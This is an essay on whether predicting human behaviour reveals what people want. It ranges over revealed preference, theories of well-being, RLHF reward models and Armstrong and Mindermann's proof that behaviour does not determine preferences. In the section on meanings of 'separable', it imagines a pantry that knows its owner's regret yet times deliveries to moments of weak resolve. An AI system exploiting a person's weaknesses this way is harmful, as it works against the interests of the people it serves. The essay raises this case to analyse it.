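# Is predicting human behaviour separable from understanding human interests?

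## What is the difference between predicting people and knowing what they want?

Many computer systems learn from records of human behaviour. A recommender, the program that picks which posts or videos a service shows next, learns from clicks and viewing time. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from text that people wrote and later from people's ratings of its answers. These systems are often good at predicting what people will do, say and approve of. It is less clear whether a system that predicts a person well must also register what that person wants, or what is good for them. Economists were already arguing over a version of this question in the 1930s.

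*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) illustrates the difference with an imaginary "smart pantry" that records what its owner eats and orders groceries to match. Its maker wants only for the owner to enjoy the pantry enough to buy another or tell a friend. The milk never runs out, and the pantry occasionally orders a sample of an unfamiliar food that the owner turns out to like. But the owner has a weakness for Doritos, and until now has managed it by keeping only a few small bags in the house. The pantry's data show that Doritos disappear whenever they are there, so it orders large bags, and then more of them. The owner ends up eating far more than they want to, and is no longer sure the pantry is worth having even for free.

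The pantry correctly predicted that its owner would eat the large bags. Its designers' mistake was in what they inferred from the eating. Kleinberg et al. use the term "inversion problem" for cases like this, where the goal involves a mental state that the data do not record, so someone has to work backwards to it from behaviour. They compare it to sonar. A submarine commander receives only the times that sound pulses take to return, and needs physics to turn those times into distances, because temperature, pressure and salinity all change the speed of sound in water. Inferring wants from behaviour likewise requires a theory of how wants turn into actions, though this is easy to miss because anyone can read a list of what a person ate. More data will not help by itself, because a longer log would show more exactly how fast the owner eats the Doritos but would still not record whether they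 regret it.

People's behaviour can differ from what they want for reasons other than temptation. An algorithm that reads X-rays usually trains on radiologists' reports, so it learns what a radiologist would say about an image, but the hospital wants the radiologist's considered opinion. The two differ when the radiologist is tired. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that errors may be as much as 25% more common at the end of a shift than at the start, and they know of no medical algorithm that accounts for this. Most developers do not collect data on hours worked. Similarly, baseball's rule book defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires actually call an irregular oval that is shorter and wider, so a robot umpire trained on their calls would learn the oval. This error is easy to see because the rule book defines the correct zone, but nobody has written down what the pantry's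 owner wants.

Kleinberg et al. think such problems are nearly everywhere, and say they struggled to find a case where behaviour plainly shows the mental state behind it. They may overstate this a little, since they draw most of their examples from a literature that collects human errors. They also grant that automatic choices are usually of great value to the people who make them.

### Five things a system might learn

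"What people want" can mean several things. The owner's behaviour is eating the Doritos. Approval is a favourable reaction to something the system did, which the owner could express if the pantry had a feedback button. The owner's reflective preference is what they would choose with time, information and deliberation. This is roughly what Kleinberg et al. mean by "preferences", though they add that nobody can hope to measure the true ones, "whatever that may even mean". The owner may also wish not to crave Doritos, which is a meta-preference, a preference about which preferences to have. The owner's interest is what is good for them, whether or not they choose it or approve of it.

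Most of the time these agree, which is why one word serves for all of them. But any two can come apart.

| What comes apart | A case |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and approval | A reader opens every link about a celebrity quarrel and presses "show me less of this" each time. |
| Behaviour and reflective preference | The pantry's owner finishes the large bag, having decided in a calmer hour to keep only small ones. |
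| Behaviour and meta-preference | A smoker lights another cigarette and would prefer not to prefer smoking. |
| Behaviour and interest | A household buys identical electricity from the dearer supplier because the tariffs are hard to compare. |
| Approval and reflective preference | A client warmly thanks an adviser for a cheerful forecast that she would reject if she saw the figures. |
| Approval and meta-preference | A man laughs at a cruel joke, asks for another and wishes that he did not find them funny. |
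| Approval and interest | A two-year-old is delighted with the parent who hands over more chocolate. |
| Reflective preference and meta-preference | A car salesman wants to like useless accessories, because liking them helps him sell them. On reflection he would never buy one. |
| Reflective preference and interest | A brilliant mathematician who knows all her options decides to spend her life counting blades of grass. |
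| Meta-preference and interest | A woman wants to become someone who gives away nearly all she earns, and would live worse for it. |

The smoker and the salesman appear in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. In the full story, by the philosopher Elijah Millgram, the salesman loses his job and the dealer offers him a car with all the extras he has taught himself to like. He remembers how he came to like them and decides not to act on that preference.

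Not everyone would accept every row. Whether the mathematician is harming herself depends on what makes a life go well. In a long tradition in economics, a preference is just a pattern in what somebody chooses, and if that is right, several of the rows describe nothing.

### Preference as the pattern of choice

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson complained that even up-to-date theories of consumer demand showed "vestigial traces of the utility concept". Utility had meant something like satisfaction, a quantity inside the consumer that nobody knew how to measure. Samuelson proposed deriving the laws of demand from observable choices alone. In this approach, a person counts X as at least as good as Y if they choose X from some set of options containing both. Much of the theory then rests on one rule of consistency, the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference: if a person chooses X when Y is available,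 they must never choose Y and not X from another set containing both.

*The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) recounts two results that extended this approach. In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker showed that a strengthened set of such rules has the same consequences for demand as a theory that starts from preferences. In 1967, Sydney Afriat worked out how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. Economists now fit a utility function to observed choices and use it to predict others. A recommender system does something very similar with clicks.

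Beck separates this set of tools from two stronger claims that share its name. One is that choices are the only evidence economists should use. The other is that saying Ann prefers tea to coffee means only that she would choose tea in some circumstances where coffee is available. This second claim denies the gap between predicting people and knowing what they want. If it is right, the pantry has learned all there is to know about its owner's preferences. It is less clear that Samuelson held this view. Moscati (2019), in *Not a behaviorist*, reviews Samuelson's early papers and finds that from about the middle of 1938 onwards he advocated ordinal utility, the theory that begins from a ranking of options. The bluntest statements came much later, as when Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote in 2008 that "standard economics does not address mental processes".

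The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen objected for decades to the idea of revealed preference, partly because of its name. Saying that choices "reveal" a preference assumes that the preference is separate from the choice, so a given choice may or may not reveal it. *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, which sets out this argument, adds that people sometimes make strategic choices to hide what they prefer.

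In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen objects that economists use a single ranking to record a person's interests, represent their welfare, express their view of what ought to be done and describe what they choose. Someone whose one ranking did all this might be consistent, but Sen says that such a person "must be a bit of a fool" (quoted in *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006). His argument rests on a distinction between sympathy and commitment. You feel sympathy if hearing of another person's torture makes you feel sick, so stopping it improves your own welfare too. Your concern is commitment if the torture leaves you feeling no worse but you think it wrong and are ready to act against it, even if doing so leaves you worse off. A person who acts from commitment knowingly chooses an option that is worse for them, so an observer who infers their welfare from their choices will wrongly conclude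 that the option was better for them.

Sen's remedy was to let a person rank whole rankings of preferences, such as the one they act on now, the one they would have if they cared only about themselves, and the one they think a decent person would have. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes him: "We need to consider rankings of preference rankings to express our moral judgments". This brought the idea of a meta-preference into the economic debate, and there is no obvious way to represent one in a record of choices between teas and coffees.

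A later objection attacks the notion of consistency on which the whole method depends. Suppose Erna, a dinner guest, politely takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but would have taken the apple if there had also been an orange. Or suppose a visitor stays for tea when the only alternative is going home, but goes home when the host offers a choice of tea or cocaine. Both break the rules of consistency, because adding an option reverses their choice between the original two. But both choices make sense to anyone who knows about manners and what an offer of cocaine suggests about a host. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, concluded that we cannot tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. A predictor could learn Erna's habits with fruit without knowing about politeness, but it would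 need to know about politeness to infer from those habits that she likes apples.

Defenders of revealed preference reply that the options should be described more finely. Erna chose between *taking the last apple* and nothing, rather than between an apple and nothing, and her choices are consistent under that description. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts that the economist must then say something about the agent's mind to specify the options, but argues that this limited concession leaves preference itself behavioural. Beck discusses a similar case, in which Sam swallows a whole spoonful of wasabi, believing it to be avocado. An observer who inferred that Sam prefers to eat wasabi by the spoonful would predict Sam's later choices badly.

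Beck is not persuaded by this defence. If preferences are choices, then "she ordered the falafel because she preferred it" means only that she ordered it because she ordered it, and economists plainly mean more than that. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, likewise treat preferences as real things that nobody observes directly, like electrons. The dispute continues, partly over what economists should mean by "preference".

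Winning that argument would do little to help the behaviourist here, though. Even if economists use "preference" as shorthand for a pattern of choice, and the pantry has learned its owner's preferences in that sense, the owner is still unhappy. The definition gives no reason to think that satisfying a preference does anyone any good. Samuelson made this clear in a 1937 paper on how people weigh the present against the future, where he wrote that "any connection between utility as discussed here and any welfare concept is disavowed".

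### What "interest" could mean

If a person's choices don't determine what is good for them, something else must. Philosophers usually sort their answers into three families, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* shows that each faces cases that give reason to prefer another.

Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Jeremy Bentham measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. On this measure, a long enough life as a barely conscious oyster with a faint background pleasure must be better than eighty good years as a human being. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this result by arguing that some pleasures are better in kind. Robert Nozick raised a different objection to hedonism. He imagined an experience machine that would give you whatever experiences you most value, such as writing a great novel,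 without your ever knowing that you were plugged in. Many people think that plugging in would be a mistake even from a selfish point of view. If they are right, how well a life goes depends on more than how it feels from the inside.

Desire theories say that the something is getting what you want. You wanted to write a novel, and on the machine you have not written one. Economists adopted these theories because pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices can be observed. But the simple version, on which satisfying a current desire always makes a person better off, gives absurd results. An angry adolescent who wants to shoot himself to get back at his mother would not benefit from doing it. Adding up satisfied desires over a whole life does not fix the problem either. Derek Parfit imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every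 morning, with an unlimited free supply. Each dose satisfies a strong desire, so a lifetime of doses would produce a very high total, but nobody thinks that is a reason to start taking the drug.

That example is relevant to recommender systems, because a system that both creates a desire and satisfies it would get full credit under the additive theory.

One repair is to give priority to desires about the shape of one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to become an addict. The orphan monk is a problem for this version. He entered the monastery as a small child and may now stay or leave to work as a cook or a gardener. He has no idea what the other lives would be like, so he stays, though his life might well have gone better outside. A further repair is to appeal to informed desire, so that what is best for a person is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts. John Rawls's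 example of the grass-counting mathematician is an objection to this version, because she knows the facts and still wants to count grass. Some philosophers accept that counting grass is then the best life for her. Others take the case to show that wanting things doesn't make them good, and that people want to write novels because they already think novels worth writing.

The third family of theories lists goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that benefit people whether or not they enjoy or want them. Critics usually complain that this is elitist. Some theorists respond with a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit a person only if they also enjoy or want them. Even if something is good for people, that does not by itself justify forcing it on them.

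A machine would have to do different things under each of these theories. A pantry based on hedonism needs to track how its owner feels over years, not only at the moment of eating. One based on informed desire needs to estimate what the owner would want if they knew more, which is very close to reflective preference. One based on an objective list might have to register that the owner has stopped eating with friends, even if the owner has never minded. Data on eating cannot settle which of these pantries the designers should want.

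### Whether there is a true preference to find

Reflective preference looks like a sensible compromise because it respects the person's own judgement, unlike an objective list, and discounts their slips, unlike raw behaviour. Many behavioural economists have adopted some version of it. They treat a choice that breaks the rules of rational choice as a mistake, then try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without the mistake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that people may not have underlying, error-free preferences to reconstruct.

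In a 1990 experiment, Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked some students to choose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. They gave other students the mug first and asked at which of the same prices they would sell it. Students in both groups would leave with either a mug or cash, but the median value was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. It is hard to think of a good reason for the difference, so one of the figures seems to be a mistake, but the experiment doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

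The same difficulty arises with snacks. Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen offered workers a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers who chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch. The time of day when workers choose seems irrelevant to what they should eat next week, but that doesn't settle whether they truly prefer an apple or a Mars bar.

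The usual way to identify what a person wants is to ask what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues take this literally and imagine SuperReasoner, who is just like an ordinary man called Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, the memory of an IBM supercomputer and Gandhi's willpower. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake if it is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner's powers don't imply that he would be unaffected by the cake's position. He knows more about cake than Joe does and can resist it if he decides to, but neither ability determines how much he likes it. If his choice still depends on the display, then removing Joe's limitations has left preferences as unstable as his original choices. Infante and colleagues argue that to assume otherwise is to picture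 a perfectly rational agent inside each person, surrounded by a faulty psychological shell, though psychologists have found no such agent.

*The econ within or the econ above* replies that purification doesn't need this inner person. On its account, what matters is structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together), not procedural rationality (how well they reasoned). That helps with the psychology, but it is less clear that it shows what a mug is worth, since a person's attitudes could fit together at either price.

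Infante and colleagues allow that people can make mistakes. A household that buys the same electricity at a higher price has made one, because price gives an independent ranking of the options. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel also propose a cautious kind of purification, which discards choices made while a person's reasoning was impaired, keeps the comparisons on which the remaining choices agree, and leaves everything else unranked. So a person may definitely prefer paying less and not being lied to, but have no preference between a mug and five dollars. A system that aims at reflective preferences would then have to handle gaps in those preferences as well as noise in its data. Infante and colleagues' argument is about preferences, so a hedonist can still say that the apple or the Mars bar will make the worker happier, although people's reports of their own happiness also shift with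 whatever they are thinking about.

### What each system learns to predict

A training program contains a record of something people did and a measure of how far off the system's prediction was, but none of these distinctions.

A recommender starts from a log in which each entry pairs a user and an item with what happened next: a click or no click, the minutes watched, a like, a reply. Training adjusts the recommender's internal numbers to fit the log, raising the estimated chance of a click where the user clicked and lowering it where the user scrolled past. When the user next opens the service, the recommender makes an estimate for each candidate item and puts the highest near the top. Companies differ in the details, and many combine estimates of several reactions, using weights they choose. But as Kleinberg et al. describe it, a prediction of engagement always decides the ranking. The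 log doesn't show whether users are later glad they engaged unless somebody asks them.

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. The training program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability p that it gave to the token that did come next:

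penalty = −log p

If the model gave the right token a probability near 1, the penalty is close to zero. If the probability was one in a thousand, the penalty is large. Training repeats this over trillions of tokens, adjusting the model each time to reduce the penalty. So a base model learns to predict what writers write. The writers had never seen the model's output, so they weren't reacting to it, but their text is full of people reacting to one another. They complain about purchases and explain why they left their jobs, and some of them describe the regret that the pantry's log leaves out.

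Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. It usually starts with example answers, written by people or drafted by other models, and the model learns to predict these with the same penalty as before. The difference is in the text, which now shows how a good assistant would reply. After that comes feedback. Raters see two answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. Collecting a human verdict on every answer the assistant produces in training would take far too long, so the developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the verdicts. It gives each answer a score r, and in the standard set-up the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

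P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If two answers have equal scores, a rater is equally likely to pick either one, and a lead of two points raises the chance of picking the higher-scoring answer to about 88%. These predictions depend only on the difference between the scores. Adding ten to every score would not change them, so no score marks the point where an answer becomes good for the person who asked. The scores predict which answer a rater is likely to pick, but both answers may be bad.

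Then the assistant writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Training usually also penalizes the assistant for drifting too far from the model it started as. The reward model learns to predict approval, while the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers also use rewards that don't depend on a rater's approval, such as whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid, although someone still has to choose what to test.

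### Three meanings of "separable"

The claim that predicting people is separable from understanding their interests can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

The claim that the two are separable can mean that behavioural data do not determine interests. Two people might finish every bag in their pantries at the same speed, though one is perfectly happy and the other lies awake resolving to do better. If their records match, no one can tell them apart from the records alone. Whether enough further observation would always distinguish them is partly a mathematical question.

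The claim that prediction is separable from understanding interests can mean that a trained system can predict people well without representing their interests. A system represents something, in the sense used here, if it has an internal state that varies with that thing and affects the output. An automated pantry that stored only "Doritos gone by Tuesday" would predict well without representing anything about its owner's good. But if owners who regret Tuesday's bag tend to cancel Thursday's order, a pantry that tracks regret will predict better than one that doesn't, and training may produce such a pantry even though no designer asked for it.

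Or it can be a claim about what guides the system, which may represent a person's interests without acting on them, as people often do. A good confidence trickster, for example, knows what the victim needs. A pantry that tracked its owner's regret but was trained to maximise eating might time its deliveries for the evenings when the owner's resolve was weakest, so more accurate knowledge of the owner would make the owner worse off.

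None of these claims follows from the others. Your behaviour and words may not determine your interests, but a friend who has only those to go on still often knows what would be good for you, presumably by assuming that you are much like other people. Even if behaviour did determine interests, a predictor might never work them out, just as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing whether White can force a win.

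These claims also call for different evidence. A proof could settle the claim about data without anyone building a system. Testing the claim about representation requires looking inside a trained model, or finding predictions it could not make without that representation. For the claim about guidance, it helps to study cases where the system must choose between the answer a person will approve of and the answer that would serve them.

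## Would perfect prediction of behaviour reveal what a person wants?

The pantry has only a log of what its owner ate. A fuller record would include what the owner says when a friend mentions the Doritos, whether they would pay for a lock on the cupboard, and what they would do in kitchens that don't exist yet. In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagines an observer who has all of this in a table listing what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and who has unlimited computing power to study it. The observer's task is to find any reasonable approximation of what the person wants. Christiano calls this the "easy" version because it removes every practical obstacle, and he thinks it is still wide open.

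*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) starts from the same complete table of behaviour and proves that the table alone does not determine what the person wants.

### Splitting behaviour into wants and planning

Their proof treats a person as two parts. A reward function, R, gives a number to each action in each situation for how much the person values it. A planner, p, is whatever turns those values into behaviour, including all the person's biases, forgetfulness and lack of foresight. The result is a policy, π, which is a complete rule giving the person's action in every situation:

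p(R) = π

The observer already knows the person's policy, π, so watching them any longer would teach it nothing. It wants to infer their reward function, R, from π. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). They usually choose p, the planner that turns R into π, in advance, for example by assuming that people always take the best action or that they take better actions more often, and then solve for R. Armstrong and Mindermann ask what happens if the observer doesn't know p either.

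Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces π satisfies the theorem. Trying to infer the reward function from the policy alone is a bit like trying to work out a number when you know only that it and another number add up to ten.

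A guest who can eat or decline the crisps on offer always eats them, and the host wants to do what is best by the guest's own values. At least three descriptions of the guest fit this behaviour.

| How the guest plans | Value of eating | Value of declining | Predicted behaviour | What the host should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rationally, taking the action with the higher value | 1 | 0 | Eats | Refill the bowl |
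| Anti-rationally, taking the action with the lower value | 0 | 1 | Eats | Remove the bowl |
| Indifferently, eating whatever the values are | 0 | 0 | Eats | Nothing |

If the host watched the guest at a hundred more parties, all three descriptions would still predict the guest's behaviour correctly every time. Asking the guest helps less than one might hope, because the policy already covers what the guest would say. Someone who loves crisps and plans rationally will say "yes, please", and so will someone who hates crisps and always picks the words that serve their own interests worst.

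Nobody believes that anyone is anti-rational about everything. For a single choice, though, the second row is roughly how the pantry's owner would describe themselves, while the first is the description inferred from their pantry.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare the result to David Hume's argument that no collection of facts about what is the case implies what ought to be. They also put it in terms of probability. To work out how strongly a policy supports a reward function, the observer has to average over planners:

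P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) × P(p), summing over every planner p

The last term is how likely each planner was before any behaviour was observed. The observed behaviour does not determine this probability, and the left-hand side cannot be calculated without it.

### How much a helper could lose

Suppose a helper has to act without knowing the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the damage by regret, which is how much less value the helper's policy produces than the best available policy, judged by that reward function. They show that whatever policy the helper follows, some reward function makes that policy's regret at least half of the worst regret possible.

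They take this bound from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* studies machines with unreliable reward signals, such as a house robot whose sensor short-circuits in the shower and registers maximum reward. The proof pairs each reward function with its mirror image, in which whatever was worth 1 is worth 0 and whatever was worth 0 is worth 1. Under the original function, let M be the highest total any policy can earn, m the lowest, and G the helper's total. The helper's regret is then M − G. Under the mirror image, the worst policy becomes the best, so the helper's regret is G − m. The two regrets add up to M − m whatever the helper does, so at least one of them must be half of M − m or more.

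The host can refill the bowl of crisps with probability q and otherwise remove it. The host's expected loss is 1 − q if the guest likes crisps, and q if the guest would rather not eat them. The host can minimise the larger of these two losses by tossing a coin, which gives an expected loss of a half in either case. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) has a similar example in which one of two states is the good one, and a helper that doesn't know which can only alternate between them and lose half the attainable value.

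This result is weaker than it may sound. Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction describes the potential regret as "near-maximal", but the theorem guarantees only half the maximum, and only in the worst case. A host who thinks that nearly everyone who eats crisps likes them will expect to lose very little by refilling the bowl, though that belief is about planners and the host didn't get it from the table of behaviour. Everitt and colleagues call their version of the result unsurprising, since it allows any relation between the observed reward and the true one. One reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper for NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference that accepted it, thought their bound added little to Everitt and colleagues' and advised putting the emphasis on simplicity.

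### Why the simplest explanation may be wrong

Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, and scientists choose among them by preferring simple ones. An observer might likewise prefer simple explanations of people's behaviour. The anti-rational guest looks contrived, so perhaps this preference would rule out that guest and leave the sensible one.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. If a planner and reward function fit a person's behaviour, applying the planner to the reward function gives that person's policy. So the shortest description of the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy alone.

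But a programmer who has the policy needs only a few more instructions to build any of these pairs:

- a planner that always produces π, with a reward function that is zero everywhere
- a greedy planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else
- an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with the negative of that same reward function.

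Armstrong and Mindermann call these pairs degenerate. According to the first pair, the person wants nothing. According to the second, everything they have done was exactly right, including the things they regret, and according to the third, it was all exactly wrong. All three pairs are almost as simple as the simplest possible explanation of the person's behaviour.

The same trick works on the correct answer. Suppose somebody found the true planner p and reward function R. Define −p as the planner that first reverses the sign of any reward function and then does what p would do. Then

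(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Adding two minus signs makes a program only slightly longer, so an explanation in which the person wants the opposite of what they really want is about as simple as the true one.

These results are theorems only for programming languages that can carry out the conversions in at most c extra symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if c is "intuitively low enough", which makes this part of the argument semi-formal. They admit that someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the one-character name "0" and every other pair has an enormously long name. There is no agreed rule for excluding such languages. Still, the conversions mostly amount to finding a maximum and changing a sign, which any ordinary language does easily.

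The size of c matters more than this suggests. The usual way to turn simplicity into probability halves an explanation's probability with each extra bit of length, so an explanation only ten bits longer than the simplest is about a thousand times less probable. One of the NIPS reviewers complained that the submitted version gave no upper limit on its constant, and the published version doesn't put a number on c either. A preference for simplicity might favour the true pair over its mirror image after all, but only because of a difference of a few symbols that depends on the choice of language.

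Armstrong and Mindermann's last step is a conjecture that the correct pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones, so a preference for simplicity would select against it. They cannot prove this, because they define the correct pair as one that matches human judgements about what is rational, and nobody can write those judgements down. They argue instead that such a pair would have to contain a great deal of detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. A correct pair would have to specify how large this bias is for each person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Human judgements of rationality also vary. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about which choices were rational in a puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after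 hearing an argument. A description of a person's biases therefore also contains information about whoever judged them to be biases.

This is the weakest part of the argument, because it supports the claim that the correct pair is complex, but the conjecture requires the pair to be more complex than the policy. If people act by combining wants with imperfect planning, the shortest program for producing their behaviour might contain the correct planner and reward function as parts. The degenerate pairs, built on top of the policy, would then be slightly longer than the correct pair. Armstrong and Mindermann's best evidence against this is that people have thought about rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple way to infer wants from behaviour. They describe this evidence as indicative but not a proof.

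A critic might also say that the argument proves too much. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and they can do physics even though there are degenerate splits, such as one where the laws do nothing and the "starting conditions" list everything that ever happens. But I think the cases differ in what is left over once prediction is perfect.

Perfect prediction of behaviour would not reveal what a person wants. A host who knew what a guest would do in every possible situation would still not know whether to refill the guest's bowl. Prediction achieves more in physics, where knowing the outcome of every possible experiment would provide most of what the field is for.

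### Ambiguities that more observation can remove

Inverse reinforcement learning researchers knew long before this that behaviour leaves reward functions uncertain. The ambiguities they found are milder, because they remain even when the observer knows the planner, and most are harmless or can be resolved.

The simplest ambiguity is in the choice of units. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent who values four states at 1, 2, 3 and 4 will behave exactly like one who values them at 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change what the agent prefers, just as counting in dollars or cents doesn't change what a shop earns.

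Reward shaping is less obvious. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ like this:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with earlier ones. Suppose a walker earns a dollar for each step towards home and loses a dollar for each step away. If later dollars count as much as earlier ones, walking in a circle earns nothing and every route home earns the same bonus, so the best route stays the same. Someone watching can't tell whether the walker enjoys each step towards home or only the arrival. Ng and colleagues proved that shaping and positive rescaling are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best policies in every environment.

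Behaviour in a single environment leaves much more doubt about what an agent wants, but experiments can reduce it. A mouse that always turns left in a maze may want the water on the left or the cheese further down the same corridor. If an experimenter blocks the corridor beyond the water, the mouse's next choice will help show which it wants. Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter who can design the environments freely can recover an agent's reward function, up to its units, from a small number of them, unless the agent values everything equally.

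Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, calculate how much an agent's behaviour leaves unknown about its rewards. With n states and k actions, there are n × k rewards to find. If the agent chooses at random but favours better actions, the observer learns k probabilities in each state. These must add up to 1, so they provide only n × (k − 1) independent facts, leaving n numbers undetermined. Watching the same agent under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the rewards up to a single constant. The result assumes that the observer knows how the agent plans, including how random its choices are.

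Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, find that most of the remaining ambiguity is harmless to an observer who only wants the best policy for the environment where they collected the data, but it can be serious elsewhere. Suppose someone buys tickets for a lottery with a one-in-ten chance of winning. They may value a win at 10 and a loss at 0, or they may enjoy the draw itself and value either outcome at 1. A ticket is worth 1 on average either way, so both valuations predict the same purchases. If the chance of winning rises to one in two, a ticket is worth 5 under the first valuation and still 1 under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, when the chances change widely enough, a reward function learned from behaviour in the old environment may be almost any function in the new one.

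Observing people in new environments does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. Suppose the host offers the guest money to leave the crisps alone. A rational guest who values the crisps at 1 will refuse an offer of 0.5 and accept an offer of 2. A second guest, whose values all have the opposite sign, including the value of money, and who always chooses the option with the lowest value, will do the same. When the offer is 0.5, eating is worth −1 and taking the money is worth −0.5, so this guest eats. When the offer is 2, taking the money is worth −2, so the guest takes it. The host can therefore find out how much money it takes to change the guest's mind without learning whether the guest wants either the crisps or the money, or would be better off with neither.

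### Evidence from inside the head

The theorems consider only behaviour, but there is other evidence about people. Brains have to work quickly, for example, so an observer might reject explanations that would take too long to compute. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this in an appendix. The pair with no wants runs as fast as the policy, so a time limit can't rule it out. The greedy pair seems slower, because it has to run the policy once for every available action to find which one earns the reward. They avoid this delay by making the extra assumption that the planner can read the reward function's program, detect that it only encodes the policy, and run the policy once. They only sketch the proof.

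Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex rules out all three degenerate pairs, but an observer could still divide the possible situations in two and treat the person as indifferent in one half and greedy in the other. Someone could keep excluding cases like this by hand, but each exclusion would depend on their own idea of what people are like.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision is more promising. In another appendix, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and want to flatter him by letting him win. Instead of folding, she calls, which means she matches his bet and they compare hands. The call fits either goal, but how she decided on it shows which one she has. If she worked out the odds from the cards, she expected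 to win and wants the money. If she judged from Bob's confidence that he had the tens, she expected to lose and wants to flatter him.

So knowledge of the brain could settle questions that behaviour leaves open, but it would still need interpretation. The example works only because the steps in Alice's procedure are already labelled, with names such as "cards" and "Bob's behaviour". In a short talk about the paper, Armstrong draws a diagram of an agent with boxes for knowledge and preferences, then erases the labels. Both boxes affect the choice of action and both change with new observations, so someone who had only the diagram could label them either way. The AI researcher Daniel Filan objected that being in the head and affecting decisions isn't enough to make something a preference. Armstrong agreed, but said that each further fact we know about preferences rules out more of the wrong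 answers, and he hoped that not too many would be needed.

### How people manage it

People constantly infer what others want, often correctly. Tan, Mann and colleagues observe in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* that we can tell what someone is trying to do even when they fail, which is how we know when to help. Their program does something similar by assuming that people plan only a limited way ahead.

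Armstrong and Mindermann accept this and think it shows that people share assumptions they did not learn from observation. These assumptions, which they call normative, are beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake. For example, most hosts refill the bowl without considering whether the guest might be anti-rational, and most guests do want more.

That reply explains why people agree, but people can agree and still be wrong, and they don't always agree. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In an example closer to recommenders, Armstrong's talk describes a programmer who writes a filter to remove clickbait, sees it remove something worthwhile, and fixes the "bug". Nothing in the data marked the removal as an error. The programmer made that value judgement, which will usually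 suit the users because their values are similar to the programmer's.

It is unclear how much a designer would have to supply. Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic and a pessimistic possibility. In the optimistic case, the designer labels a few examples of biases and preferences and adds the assumption that people are at least weakly rational. A program could then make sense of everything people have written about their own minds, including the psychology literature, which would otherwise be only more behaviour to predict. In the pessimistic case, a few labels don't generalise, because biases and preferences don't fall into two clear categories. Armstrong thinks that the effect of an irrelevant number on what someone will pay is formally very similar to a taste, and quite unlike racial bias or hindsight bias. A program that learned from examples of one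 of these biases might misclassify the others.

### Prediction and doing better

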